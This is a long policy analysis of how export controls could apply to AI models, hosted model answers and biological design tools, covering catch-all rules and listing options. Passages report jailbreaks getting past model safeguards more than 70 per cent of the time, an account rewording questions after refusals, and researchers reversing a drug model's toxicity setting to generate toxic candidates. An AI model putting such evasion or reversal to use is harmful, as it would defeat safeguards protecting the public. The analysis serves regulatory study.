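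The law also treats them differently. In the November rule, BIS placed the licence requirement on the chips, which are physical goods plainly under its authority, and made the requirement depend on who will use them. It did not declare that using a chip remotely is an export. This approach is compatible with the old advisory opinions, but it offers little help with hosted models, because an American provider that runs a model on chips in the United States may have no chip to export, re-export or transfer to a new user.

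The threshold would also miss most biological work. Some academic groups can afford to train a protein-folding model, and running one takes far less computing power than training it. A weapons programme would not need a data centre nearly as large as those the rule covers to use a biological design tool.

### When an answer is controlled technology

The case for controlling a model's answers starts with the definition of technology, which depends on what the information is, not who produced it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that American law clearly covers AI answers for this reason. A schematic for a missile's guidance system is equally useful to a foreign army whether an engineer or a model drew it. The article also warns that a model can revise a design on request and explain what went wrong with it, as a consultant would.

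The Law Reform Institute worked with an expert in classifying military technology to question public models from four leading American developers about several types of weapons and other defence articles. It used straightforward questions and no jailbreaks. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category.

The result shows that models can produce information that looks controlled, but not how often they do. The institute did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct. It also kept the categories secret, to avoid giving readers a guide, so the test does not show what the models would reveal about chemical or biological items.

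The Australia Group's definition also doesn't depend on who or what wrote the information. A model's answer can meet it even when the model itself can't, because a page of unpublished detail on sealing a listed fermenter is specific regardless of what else the model contains.

Most answers about biology would still not qualify. In Britain, for example, advice on keeping a culture at a steady temperature would normally fail the "required" test because it applies equally to a 10-litre vessel and a 50-litre one.

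Models sometimes generate plausible but false details, a problem that rarely arises with a company's own drawings. A made-up production step that doesn't work is hardly "necessary" for production, but the provider can't easily tell whether an answer it has sent is correct. To prove a violation, officials might need an expert, or even a laboratory, to check the information.

A design tool usually returns a sequence rather than an explanation. If the British company's hosted model returns a sequence for a more stable variant of a listed toxin, that sequence is recorded information for developing a listed item, and the company has probably exported technology to the hospital that requested it. Some outputs could be software instead. For example, a language model might write a program that both designs genes and builds them on a listed DNA synthesizer. That program could fall under the Group's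 software entry even though the model that wrote it does not.

This theory avoids the main weakness of the June order, because a user clearly receives an answer but does not receive the model. Rozenshtein has raised it as a possible basis for American controls. Harvard Law Review replies that the order covered whole models, named no controlled items that the answers would help to develop, and restricted answers that did not yet exist. A government relying on this theory would have to regulate particular answers, or at least particular kinds of answer.

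### Who exports an answer

The Group's definition of export describes an act but does not specify who performs it, so national law must identify the exporter. In the United States, the exporter is the person with the authority to "determine and control" the sending of an item abroad. Just Security concludes that, for a closed model, the most defensible choice is the company that developed it and gave the user access. The user abroad is the recipient, and only the company can add safeguards, screen customers or close accounts.

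The result is odd because the provider did not choose the subject, may never read the answer and may have tried to prevent it. A manufacturer that emails fermenter drawings at least knows it has them. But civil liability for export violations in the United States is strict, so the government need not prove intent. Just Security infers that a user's jailbreak would not automatically free the provider of responsibility.

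British guidance leads to a similar result by different reasoning. When someone accesses technology from overseas, the guidance treats the exporter as located wherever the person who "makes available" the technology is. It also holds the technology's owner responsible rather than the cloud provider. This works well when a company adds its own documents to another firm's model. If a British toxin manufacturer builds an assistant on an American model, loads it with production records and gives a Brazilian partner an account, the manufacturer owns the technology in the answers and needs the licence. The American developer's position resembles the cloud provider's.

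It works less well when nobody supplied the information. If a general model combines things it learned in training into a new production method, the method may have no owner in the ordinary sense. The provider is then also the best candidate under the British approach, because it made the answer available.

Users can be exporters in other situations. A researcher in London who receives an answer containing controlled technology and emails it to São Paulo has exported it. If a Brazilian engineer uploads a fermenter drawing to a British service and downloads it again, British guidance does not require a licence for the download. If a model corrected the drawing first, the provider might need a licence for the correction, because it would be new information.

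### Answers assembled from public sources

Providers can point out that language models learn largely from public text. If an answer repeats a passage from a published textbook, the information is in the public domain and needs no licence, even when it comes from a model. This exemption probably covers the great majority of answers about listed items.

The difficult cases are answers that no single source contains. Just Security argues that a model can create controlled information that nobody has published, either by combining scattered public facts into structured guidance or by going beyond them. The argument is persuasive where the model goes beyond its sources. The Dutch court in the bird flu case took the same view of research by people when it held that the team's new results were not in the public domain just because the methods had been published.

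The argument is weaker when the model only collects facts. The Group exempts technology that has been made available without restrictions, and if every step of a method is public, a list of the steps adds convenience but little information. An answer that selects among public methods falls between these two cases. Ten papers may describe ten ways to purify a protein, and the useful knowledge may be which of them works at a large scale. If that isn't in any of the papers and the model works it out, the selection is new information even though the methods were already published.

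Officials would have trouble applying this distinction. To show that an answer was not public, they would have to search the literature for it, and the provider often can't identify which training documents led to it. The answer's wording may also mislead them, because a model can restate public information in new words or produce what looks like a textbook passage with an important number changed.

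An answer also does not become public just because anyone can open an account and ask for it. The model generates it for one person, and Just Security argues that this is not publication to an unlimited audience. British guidance is stricter and does not treat technology as public if people need a password for it or must get it from a supplier who controls the supply. If the user posts the answer on a public website, later readers can rely on the exemption, but the provider sent the answer before it was public.

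Open-weight models complicate the point because anyone with the hardware can generate much the same answer without the company that hosts the model. The Group's text does not settle whether the information was already available in the public weights or becomes available only when someone asks the right question. A user in Brazil who runs the downloaded model at home receives no transmission from abroad, so the answer is not exported.

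### Tailored advice as technical assistance

Some conversations with a model fit the Group's definition of technical assistance rather well. A user who reports a failed production run, answers the model's questions and receives a diagnosis is getting what a consultant would provide. The definition does not require the helper to be human, although the governments that wrote it presumably had engineers and instructors in mind.

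Tailored advice is controlled only if it conveys specific information that is necessary for a listed item. Teaching a student to use a microscope is well outside the controls, however long or personalized the lesson. A model's output could breach the controls in a single sentence that isn't tailored to anyone, if that sentence reveals a secret production step.

For most written answers, it makes no difference whether they are labelled technical assistance or technical data, because the text of a consultation is also recorded information and officials could call it technical data. The label matters more for a long exchange in which no single reply contains enough to count. A consultant who explained a listed process over 20 short telephone calls could not sensibly claim that each call was harmless by itself. Officials could likewise look at a whole conversation with a model if the provider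 had kept it. Anthropic stores customer data from Fable for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, but a user could still spread the questions over several accounts or several companies' models.

In Britain, the ordinary export controls on calls cover only what is in a document. If a model speaks advice that exists in no document, a provider could argue that the rule doesn't apply, even though the same words on a screen would need a licence. The argument would be weaker if the system wrote the answer as text before converting it to speech.

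### Refusals and filters as compliance

If a model refuses to give controlled information, the provider exports nothing and needs no licence for that answer, so refusals and filters are an obvious way to comply. Many providers already use them to prevent misuse, but a filter built for safety does not cover the same information as a control list. It may block a published fact that seems dangerous and allow an obscure detail about a reactor's lining that is controlled.

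According to Just Security, providers probably cannot make filters match the law. Classifying one piece of information can take an expert hours. Whether a provider may legally share it also depends on the user's location and sometimes nationality, and users can lie about both. Refusing everything that might be controlled would severely limit the models' usefulness for ordinary work, because American controls cover fields from aerospace to advanced manufacturing.

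The problem is smaller for the Australia Group's lists alone. They name a limited number of pathogens, toxins and precursors, so a provider could refuse detailed production questions about all of them without affecting most users. The provider would turn away some vaccine makers and toxin researchers, including people in Japan or Canada, where an American company could send most of the same technology without a licence. Equipment would be harder to cover, since it is hard to tell whether a question about pumps or seals concerns a listed machine.

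Filters also fail. Just Security cites research in which professional testers got past models' defences more than 70 per cent of the time. Newer safeguards may do better. Anthropic says that thousands of hours of testing before Fable's release found no jailbreak that worked across a wide range of cyber tasks. It also says that many users complained the safeguards were too broad, and that no provider can currently promise perfect resistance. Under strict liability, blocking most controlled answers does not make it lawful to release the rest.

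A better option for a provider with few customers is to apply for a licence for each one. The British company could identify each hospital that wants to use its toxin model, name the hospital in a licence application, and open the account only after officials approve it. British guidance advises companies to get a licence before they give an overseas user permission to access controlled files, and requires them to cut off access when the licence expires. The provider of a chatbot with millions of users can't do this, because a licensing officer needs a specific end user to assess.

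The established method within a company is a technology control plan, which universities and defence firms use. Just Security recommends such plans for AI laboratories whose foreign employees work with unreleased models that may lack the public version's safeguards. A plan would include logs of what staff ask the model, checks on who can use it, and regular audits.

For public services, Just Security proposes that governments concentrate on the most sensitive subjects and stop expecting zero failures. The June dispute ended somewhat similarly, with the Commerce Department dropping its licence requirement in return for promises to monitor the models and report problems. But it negotiated those terms with one company over cyber risks, so other providers can't rely on them. Before providers could depend on filters and monitoring to comply with controls on chemical and biological information,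 a government would have to specify which subjects they must block, how well the filter must work, and what happens when a controlled answer gets through.

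## Controls on unlisted items and the problem of enforcement

Most AI models are not on the Australia Group's lists, but a developer may still need a licence to send one to a customer who wants it for a weapon. Catch-all controls create this requirement for unlisted items, depending on what the exporter knows, or what officials tell it, about the intended use. They can apply without proof that a model's weights are "required" for a listed toxin, but the exporter or officials must learn of the weapons purpose before the transfer.

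### The two triggers in the Guidelines

Under the Australia Group's Guidelines, each participant promises to put two rules into national law. An exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if officials inform the exporter that the item may be intended for chemical or biological weapons activities. An exporter that is aware that an unlisted item is intended to contribute to such activities must notify officials, who then decide whether to require a licence.

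Officials can act if they believe that the item "may be" intended for weapons work. An exporter has to notify them only if it is aware that the item is intended for that purpose, so an exporter that merely distrusts a customer has no duty to notify under the Group's text. The clause also doesn't expressly require the exporter to wait for an answer, although notification would achieve little if the exporter didn't wait.

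### How the EU and the United States apply the clause

The EU's version, Article 4 of *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), has the same two triggers and defines weapons use broadly, from development and production to "detection" and "identification". Officials could therefore require a licence for a model that only helps to detect biological weapons. They also don't have to decide whether weights are software or technology, because the Regulation's definition of dual-use items includes both.

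Article 4 lets member states add a third trigger, under which an exporter needs a licence if it has grounds for suspecting a weapons use. Two companies with the same doubts about the same customer can therefore have different duties, depending on which EU country each is in.

American law omits the notification step. BIS's *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, last updated in December 2024, requires an exporter to get a licence as soon as it knows that an item will be used to design, develop, produce or stockpile chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world. "Knowledge" includes "reason to know". BIS can also tell a company that it needs a licence because there is an "unacceptable risk" of such use. BIS refuses the licence if the export would contribute materially to a weapon.

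That rule covers only items subject to the American export regulations, which leaves out published information and many foreign products. A separate rule applies to "U.S. persons", who are broadly American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone in the United States. As of 13 August 2026, eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* forbids them, without a licence, to "support" chemical or biological weapons work in any country. Support includes performing "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" that work, and moving an item between foreign countries, even if the item has no connection with the United States. Both rules have applied worldwide since BIS widened them in 2005 (rule reproduced by Justia, 2005).

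BIS (2025) applied these rules to AI training in a policy statement of 13 May 2025. The statement concerns companies with headquarters in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. An exporter may need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will use them to train a model for such a company, and that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The same applies if a data centre that already has the chips starts using them for that purpose. An American who helps with the training may also need a licence, even without supplying any chips. BIS also said it could put foreign companies that train such models on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named parties, even if they had broken no American rule.

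The statement treats training a model as a possible step towards a weapon. It does not explain how a chip supplier would find out what a model is for, which is harder than finding out who ordered the chips. The two underlying rules would apply to a Brazilian customer even though the statement would not.

### A contract, an account and a download

Suppose a trading company in São Paulo asks a start-up in Boston to fine-tune a general protein design model on data the trading company will supply. The trading company won't name the laboratory that will use the model, and it wants the invoice to describe the work as something else. The proteins don't resemble anything on the Group's lists, so the finished model is not controlled technology.

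These warning signs don't prove that anyone is planning a weapon, since the customer could be hiding a commercial secret or evading tax. But the start-up can't protect itself by not asking questions, because BIS's statement says exporters may not "self-blind" to avoid needing a licence. If the answers point to a weapon, the start-up needs a licence to deliver the weights. It also needs one for the fine-tuning, even if its engineer does the work in São Paulo on a model from a Chinese developer.

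A start-up in Paris would have to notify officials if it became aware that an export was intended for weapons use. French law would determine whether suspicion alone was enough to require notification. The EU rule on technical assistance is narrower than the American rule on support because it covers only help related to listed items, unless a member state extends it. The start-up could therefore need a licence to send the finished weights but not to advise the customer on how to train its own model.

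The catch-all clause suits this kind of deal because officials have a named customer to investigate, and the weeks of work before delivery give them time to check the name against intelligence and contact the start-up. But the named customer may not be the real one. *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items* (Brockmann and Héau, 2025) describes how weapons programmes have bought goods through front companies that look legitimate, and how buyers alter end-user certificates, for example by removing a ban on re-export.

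Suppose an American provider hosts the model and notices that an account in Brazil keeps asking how to make an unlisted agent more harmful, rewording each question after a refusal. The Group's clause concerns transfers of items, so the question, as with the ordinary controls, is whether using a hosted model transfers anything except the answers. The EU's definition of export includes "making available in an electronic form" software and technology to people abroad. One could stretch that phrase to cover providing an account, although the user never obtains the software.

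The American rule on support avoids this problem because it covers services, and running a model for a customer is a service whether or not it is an export. BIS can also notify an American company that it needs a licence for an activity that "could involve" support for a weapons programme. An order on that basis to stop serving one suspicious account would be easier to defend than the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which treated access to a model as an export.

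It is less clear when a provider counts as knowing a user's purpose. If its filter flags an account that no employee reviews, it is unclear under both the European and the American texts whether the company is aware, although the American phrase "reason to know" suggests that it would be. A test of actual awareness gives providers a reason to monitor less, because a company that doesn't read its logs won't find anything it has to report. In practice, a provider with serious doubts would probably close the account, which takes minutes, rather than apply for a licence to keep it open.

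In the third case, the start-up posts the weights online and somebody downloads them anonymously. Even if the start-up believes that one of its many thousands of users will eventually misuse the model, it knows nothing about this person and so can't be aware that this particular transfer is intended for a weapon. In principle, EU officials could inform a developer before release that a weapons programme was waiting for its weights. Without such a warning, the clause doesn't apply, and after the release it is too late to stop the transfer.

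### Whether the clause covers public material

The Group's control lists exempt information in the public domain, but the catch-all clause applies to items not on those lists and does not mention public information. Article 4 of the EU Regulation has no such exemption either, although Article 8, on technical assistance, has an express one. This contrast suggests that a European developer must notify officials before knowingly emailing public weights to a weapons programme. The opposing argument is that it would be strange to control the file but exempt a conversation that conveys the same public information. The first reading fits the wording better, but the difference would rarely matter, since the programme could download the weights itself.

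A weapons programme may have more use for someone who can choose, adapt and maintain a suitable open model. The US rule on exporting items excludes published weights, but the rule on support, as it appears in the eCFR, excludes published information only from some additional restrictions on chip manufacturing. An American engineer who knowingly took a job adapting an open model for a biological weapons programme would therefore need a licence, which BIS would refuse if the work made a material contribution.

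### Why many governments prefer this to new list entries

According to Brockmann, many states would rather rely on catch-all controls and outreach to companies and researchers than quickly list an emerging technology. A list entry needs measurable characteristics, and those of a new technology may still be changing. Governments also want to protect scientific cooperation and commercial opportunities, and they may disagree about the risk or know that buyers can get the technology elsewhere. All participating governments must consent to a new entry, whereas each can use its catch-all control alone.

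A catch-all control also suits AI models because it needs no capability threshold, which a new generation of models might soon make obsolete. It also doesn't require a protein design company to get licences for sales to its ordinary customers. But if an item is listed, the exporter must apply for a licence even when it suspects nothing, which gives officials a chance to recognise a dangerous buyer. Under a catch-all control, a start-up that doesn't realise its buyer is a front company makes the sale without a licence, unless officials happen to know about the deal.

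Outreach is meant to reduce that risk by teaching exporters what to look for. Brockmann wants the Group to emphasize catch-all controls on intangible transfers more in its Guidelines and public advice. He found in 2025 that the Group, unlike the regimes for nuclear goods and conventional arms, published no guidance on specific implementation problems. He says participants apply the controls differently in some areas, including cloud computing.

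### Why a catch-all refusal does not bind other participants

Under the Group's no-undercut policy, a participant consults the country that refused an export before approving the same export itself. The policy explicitly excludes refusals under catch-all controls, and the Guidelines only encourage participants to exchange information about those refusals. If American officials stop the Boston start-up from fine-tuning the protein model, the trading company can take its order to a British firm, and the policy would not require Britain to consult the United States.

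The Guidelines don't explain the exclusion, but there is a practical reason for it. Every participant requires a licence to export a listed fermenter, so a second government will normally receive an application it can compare with the earlier refusal. An unlisted model needs no licence until officials or the exporter learn that it is intended for a weapons purpose, so the British firm may never apply for one. Catch-all refusals may also rest on intelligence that a government is reluctant to share.

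The EU has gone further than the Group. Its member states notify one another of catch-all refusals, and before one of them decides on an "essentially identical transaction", it must consult the state that refused. That state has 10 working days to say whether the two transactions match, and if it doesn't reply, they are treated as not matching. The consulting state can still approve the export, but must explain its decision to the others. The EU's definition covers any items with essentially identical technical characteristics going to the same end user or consignee, so it includes software and technology, which the Group's definition omits.

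The duty still arises only once somebody applies for a licence. Models are also hard to match with one another, because two companies could fine-tune different protein models for the same customer and produce files that have no numbers in common but do much the same job.

### Enforcement without a customs post

A French manufacturer exporting a listed fermenter has to show customs its licence. Customs can also hold up an unlisted machine if they have information that it may be meant for a weapon. But a file of model weights leaves the country without a customs declaration. SIPRI notes that such transfers are much harder for authorities to detect, and that enforcement has to rely on methods such as specialised audits that use digital forensics to find and prove violations.

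Auditors depend heavily on the exporter's records. The European Union requires exporters to keep records for at least five years after the end of the year of export. These must identify the item, the quantity, the exporter and the recipient, as well as the end use and end user where known. Officials can demand the records, and member states can give officials the power to enter an exporter's premises. But the Regulation's examples of records are invoices, manifests and transport documents, which are routine for shipments but are not created when a researcher shares a folder with a colleague abroad.

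The researcher's computer system may have recorded who opened the folder, when and from where. Such logs can show that a weights file went to Brazil, though not what the recipient did with it. For a hosted model, investigators would need the conversations, which the provider may already have deleted.

Exporters have to do most of the checking themselves. Brockmann and Héau report that many have set up systems to control who can open which files, but compliance staff, working with scientists and engineers, still do most of the work of deciding which items are controlled. In universities, scientists often lead this work. Companies now sell AI tools that help classify items and screen customers, but these have significant limitations in research-heavy fields such as biotechnology. Brockmann and Héau also warn that people could use AI to misclassify items in ways that evade the authorities' systems.

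None of this helps with people who don't know that the rules apply to them. SIPRI notes that some companies and researchers may not realise that they are exporters, or that their models and training data could fall under a control list or a catch-all control. A small AI company that has never shipped a physical product has little reason to think of itself as an exporter. *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700*, which advises research organisations, warns that foreign partners may hide their real aims and that researchers can break the rules by accident.

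The Commission's advice mentions documented enforcement actions connected to researchers but names none. The Dutch dispute over the bird flu paper concerned biological information, but it ended with a licence, not a prosecution. Within the Australia Group, prosecutors and customs officers discuss cases at a closed meeting called the Enforcement Exchange, and EU states share theirs through a confidential mechanism. The EU Regulation requires the Commission to publish the number of infringements and penalties each year, but does not require separate figures for electronic transfers or biological items. Even separate figures would be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that exporters were obeying the rules or that officials were missing violations.

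## Precedents and proposals for listing AI models

An entry on the Australia Group's lists would require a licence to export certain AI models even to customers who raise no suspicion, unlike a catch-all control. Participants have not added such an entry. Neither the biological equipment list of October 2025 nor the chemical equipment list of March 2026 has one.

At their July 2025 plenary in Sydney, Australia Group participants discussed emerging technology, including AI, and "noted both its benefits and risks" (Australia Group, 2025). The statement from the June 2026 plenary in Paris repeated this almost word for word. Participants also changed the control lists in both years, and in 2025 they added new items in response to "emerging threats", but neither statement connects these changes with AI. Because all participants have to be able to accept a plenary statement, the debate may have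 been livelier than the repetition suggests. The repetition does show that they had no joint position on AI models that they were ready to publish.

### How an entry would come about

The 2021 entry on DNA software began as an American proposal, and an AI entry would probably also start with one government. The technical experts, who met during the 2026 plenary to discuss the risks of new technologies, could then look for characteristics that an exporter can measure. The entry would also need consensus and national legislation.

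The government making the proposal would need to explain why the item belongs on the list. The usual argument is that its potential for abuse is similar to that of an item already listed. For example, the Group already listed centrifugal separators, which spin a liquid to separate out cells or other particles, when manufacturers began to sell single-use versions. The Group recently added these too, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified controlling them by their "potential for abuse comparable to that of the listed centrifugal separators".

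That comparison is harder to make for an AI model. The nearest listed item is the design software for DNA synthesizers, and a broad protein design model has no close counterpart. The experts would also have no accepted standard to borrow. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) observe in their review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, that developers and policymakers have not set clear, consistent boundaries around the riskiest capabilities.

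The next plenary is due in Paris in mid-2027, after a smaller meeting in Bratislava. National law can then take more than a year to change. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023) added to American law a change to the notes on biological safety cabinets and similar equipment, 14 months after participants had agreed to it. At that pace, an AI entry agreed at the 2027 plenary would bind American exporters in the second half of 2028. Governments can choose to move much faster, as the United States did when it adopted the DNA software entry within two months of the Group's final decision.

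### The American entry for model weights

The United States has already tried listing weights unilaterally. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security created entry 4E091, which covered the weights of AI models trained with 10^26 or more operations (single calculations, such as multiplications). This total, often called training compute, included later training such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and preparing the data.

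BIS chose training compute as a "reasonable proxy" for what a model can do because, for a given model design, more compute generally means better performance, and because developers fix a compute budget before they start. It accepted that better measures might appear. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have achieved little.

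The entry required a licence for every destination, with an exception for sending weights to firms based in 18 favoured places, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, if the recipient took specified security measures. For most other recipients, officials would start from a presumption of refusal. Membership of the Australia Group did not qualify a country for the exception, since India and Poland are both participants and neither was among the 18.

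Three exclusions narrowed the entry. It did not cover published weights, because BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time. BIS knew of no open model that had reached 10^26 operations. The entry also left out published models that someone had trained further, provided the extra training stayed within 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the relevant training total, whichever was higher. The last exclusion covered closed models no more capable than the best open one, on the grounds that nobody would have reason to steal a model no better than one they could download. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved. Exporters could classify their own models or ask BIS to do it, with technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy.

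BIS also claimed authority over some models trained abroad, whose weights could fall under the entry if the developer used advanced chips subject to American export rules. But the rule placed no new restrictions on access to hosted models. BIS described such access as a way to share the benefits of advanced AI while keeping the weights secure. Seventeen months later, the Commerce Department took nearly the opposite approach when it ordered Anthropic to stop serving foreign users.

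Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster attributes the decision to the new administration, amid protests from industry and American allies. Entry 4E091 stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) formally rescinded the regulations that had implemented the January 2025 rule and stated that BIS had never enforced them. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept some of the old rule's provisions on chips but removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026.

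This history is weak evidence about whether listing model weights can work. Most of the January 2025 rule dealt with chips, including limits on how much computing power companies could send to most countries, and opponents protested against the rule as a whole. Because BIS never enforced the entry on weights, its officials gained no experience deciding who may receive them.

The entry would also have done little to control biological design tools, although they were part of the justification for it. BIS warned that a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could help non-experts design and produce weapons, but such models fall far below the threshold it chose.

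### Training compute

Evo 2, a leading model for predicting and writing DNA sequences, falls far below the American compute threshold. According to Chan and colleagues, its developers trained it on about nine trillion base pairs, the units of DNA. Its largest version has 40 billion weights. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying the number of weights by the number of units of training data, and then by six. For Evo 2 that gives about 2 × 10^24 operations, or 2 per cent of the threshold. Someone could have trained a published model further on toxin data, using nine times the compute used to train Evo 2, and the result would still have fallen outside entry 4E091.

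The Group could set a lower threshold for biological models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order required developers to report to the government but did not restrict exports. A threshold of 10^23 operations would cover Evo 2.

A licensing officer could check compute more easily than most properties of a model. The officer could count the weights in the model file and use chip records or cloud bills to estimate how long the training took. Large training runs are expensive and leave plenty of evidence, but a laboratory that trained a model on a few of its own machines could understate the compute it used without much risk of discovery.

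The greater difficulty is that compute does not measure what a model has learned. A threshold of 10^23 would require licences for large models that design enzymes for washing powder or predict disease in crops. It would miss the British company's toxin model if the company had started with a small protein model and fine-tuned it on its own measurements with little compute. An exporter could also stay under a threshold by using a smaller model with better data, or by exporting a general model and leaving the customer to finish training it.

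Compute thresholds suit general models, whose abilities tend to grow with their size, but a biological model's abilities may depend most on the last part of its training, which uses the least compute.

### Training data on listed agents

An entry could instead cover models trained on data about the pathogens and toxins the Group lists. This would connect the model to the existing lists, and the exporter would only need to know what was in the training set.

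The scope of such an entry would depend heavily on which data count. Public databases contain genetic sequences from many listed agents, and a general protein model may learn from all of them. If training on any such sequence were enough to list a model, the entry would cover much of academic biology. Vaccine research would be among the first fields affected. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers adjusted a model using measurements of protein stability, then used it to design more stable versions of a surface protein from H5N1 bird flu, the virus in the Dutch licensing dispute. They also report that scientists used protein models during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines.

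A narrower entry could count only unpublished measurements of harmful properties, such as the potency of each variant of a toxin. That would leave out most general models but include the British company's. It would still include some defensive work, because laboratories need the same measurements to recognise dangerous variants.

Officials would have to rely heavily on the developer's records, because a weights file doesn't list the training data, and tests can show that a model contains certain information without showing which data it came from. A company could produce these records in an afternoon, but it could also deliberately leave some out.

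The simplest way around the entry is to export the model first and add the data later. As a safeguard against misuse, Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers then fine-tuned it on data from 110 harmful human viruses, and the new version had what Chan and colleagues call a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity. This result does not show that fine-tuning restored everything the developers had held back. But an export control based on training data could have applied only to the fine-tuned version, which a weapons programme would make for itself, and not to Evo 2 as released.

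### Measured capability

A capability threshold would match governments' concerns most closely. The control list entry would cover any model that performed above a set level on a defined test, whatever its size, training data or purpose.

Suitable tests exist for language models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks specialised questions about solving laboratory problems, Chan and colleagues report that the best model scored 43.8 per cent, while virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own areas. In another set of tests, every AI agent did better than the median human expert at tasks including designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory work.

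It is less certain what these scores mean outside the test. In a randomised study of 153 novices, access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve their ability to complete laboratory tasks, although those with access got somewhat further. Those models are now several generations old, and according to a later analysis, such studies understate the risk because hands-on skill is less of an obstacle than their designers assume. In a 2026 study of work done entirely on computers, novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The Group would have to decide which of these results to use, and a model could be far above a threshold based on one result and below a threshold based on another.

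If participants set the level at the performance of a human expert, the entry would cover general models that companies already sell to the public, most of whose users have no interest in virology. The American entry partly addressed this problem by excluding closed models that did no better than the best open one on an aggregate of common benchmarks. A similar exclusion would keep the Group from controlling capabilities that anyone can get by downloading an open model. National institutes would have to keep measuring the open models and agree on the results, because the Group has only a small secretariat.

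Design tools are harder to test than language models. An official can check a language model's answers against an answer key, but the only conclusive way to find out whether the toxins a tool designs are more potent is to make them. Few governments would want to do that for a licence application, so officials would probably rely on computer predictions, which may be wrong.

Exporters also need to know in advance whether an item is on the list, and a small AI company may be unable to run a demanding biosecurity test. Publishing the test would help such companies, but it would also help anyone who wanted to train a model to do badly on it. If the test were kept secret, exporters could not classify their own products.

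A model's capability also depends on the software used with it. Chan and colleagues explain that software which lets a model plan, use other programs and act on the results can make the whole system perform better than the model alone. A company could export weights that easily pass the test and let the customer add this software. Officials would also need to test weights with the safeguards removed, since the recipient can remove them.

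### Intended function

An entry could also depend on what the developer built the model to do. The Group already lists software "designed for" certain DNA synthesizers. A comparable entry might cover models designed or fine-tuned to make a listed toxin more potent or to help a listed pathogen spread.

Of the four options, this one would affect harmless work the least. It would not cover general protein models, drug discovery models or language models. It would cover some defensive projects, such as a model that searches for more potent variants of a toxin so that a laboratory can prepare an antidote, but these are few enough for officials to consider one by one.

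Officials could look for evidence of purpose in contracts, research proposals, marketing and training data labels. They could also read the objective in the training code, which specifies what the program rewards. None of this would help much with a developer that conceals its aims, and an objective is easy to change. Chan and colleagues describe a model that its developers built to find medicines and set to avoid toxicity. When researchers reversed that setting, the model listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours, including known agents. Judged by the function its developers intended, the model was harmless before that change.

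Like the DNA software entry, an AI entry could depend on both the developer's purpose and what the product can do. It might cover weights that are designed or fine-tuned to enhance a named harmful property of a listed agent and are capable of doing so. Such an entry would affect few exporters, and the capability condition would exclude, for example, a student's model that doesn't work.

Many of the models the entry covered would already be controlled technology under the existing text, so its main benefit would be certainty. BIS defined the "parameters" in entry 4E091 as any value learned during training. If the Group used the same definition, nobody would have to argue about whether weights are technology or software, or whether a particular file is "required" for a toxin. The entry could also extend to harmful functions that are not tied to a listed agent, which would cover some new agents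 that are not listed. This would be much harder to word, because a function such as binding tightly to a human cell is just as useful in a medicine.

### Controlling laboratory instruments instead

Governments can also try to limit the data people use to build biological models. On 16 January 2025, three days after entry 4E091 took effect, BIS introduced a control on two kinds of laboratory instrument that produce large biological datasets.

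The first is the flow cytometer, which measures several features of individual cells or particles. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025) placed cytometers and cell sorters in a new entry, 3A069, if they had 26 or more detectors or channels or were specially designed for spectral analysis. The second is a type of mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies molecules by their mass. The entry covered liquid chromatography mass spectrometers specially designed for "top-down" proteomics, which analyses whole proteins without first cutting them into fragments. BIS also controlled the technology for developing or producing these instruments.

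The agency linked the instruments directly to AI, warning that countries of concern could use the data to train AI systems for military purposes, including human performance enhancement, brain-machine interfaces, new synthetic materials and "possibly biological weapons". The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Commerce Implements New Controls to Address National Security Risks Related to Biotechnology* (2025) adds that scientists can analyse such datasets to find the patterns that govern how molecules, cells and organisms work.

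This approach avoids most of the problems of listing a model. An exporter can count an instrument's detectors, customs officers can inspect the shipment, and a buyer can't copy a mass spectrometer. The control exempted instruments that American regulators had cleared as medical devices, which protected many hospitals, and it required no licence for exports to a group of mostly allied countries.

It is also a very indirect way to prevent misuse of a model. The control did not apply to data already collected, much of which is public. A laboratory abroad can keep using the instruments it owns, or send samples to a partner in a country that needs no licence and receive the results by email. Those results would be controlled only if they were technology for a listed item. Most research that depends on these instruments, such as work on immunity or cancer, has nothing to do with weapons.

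BIS gave national security, regional stability and anti-terrorism as its reasons for control, rather than the chemical and biological category it uses for Australia Group items. It acted alone, so buyers could turn to manufacturers in other countries. The Group could reduce that problem by adopting the entry, and the wording would fit its equipment list well. But participants would first have to accept that an instrument belongs on a biological weapons list because of the models someone might train on its data. They have usually listed equipment because of a much closer connection to an agent.

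### Whether an entry would be worth having

Supporters of an AI entry can cite Chan and colleagues, who report that researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. No published study has yet shown a working new human pathogen designed by AI, and one analysis found that Evo 2 produced viable phages only when their genomes stayed close to known sequences. Supporters could answer that export controls are most useful before a capability becomes common.

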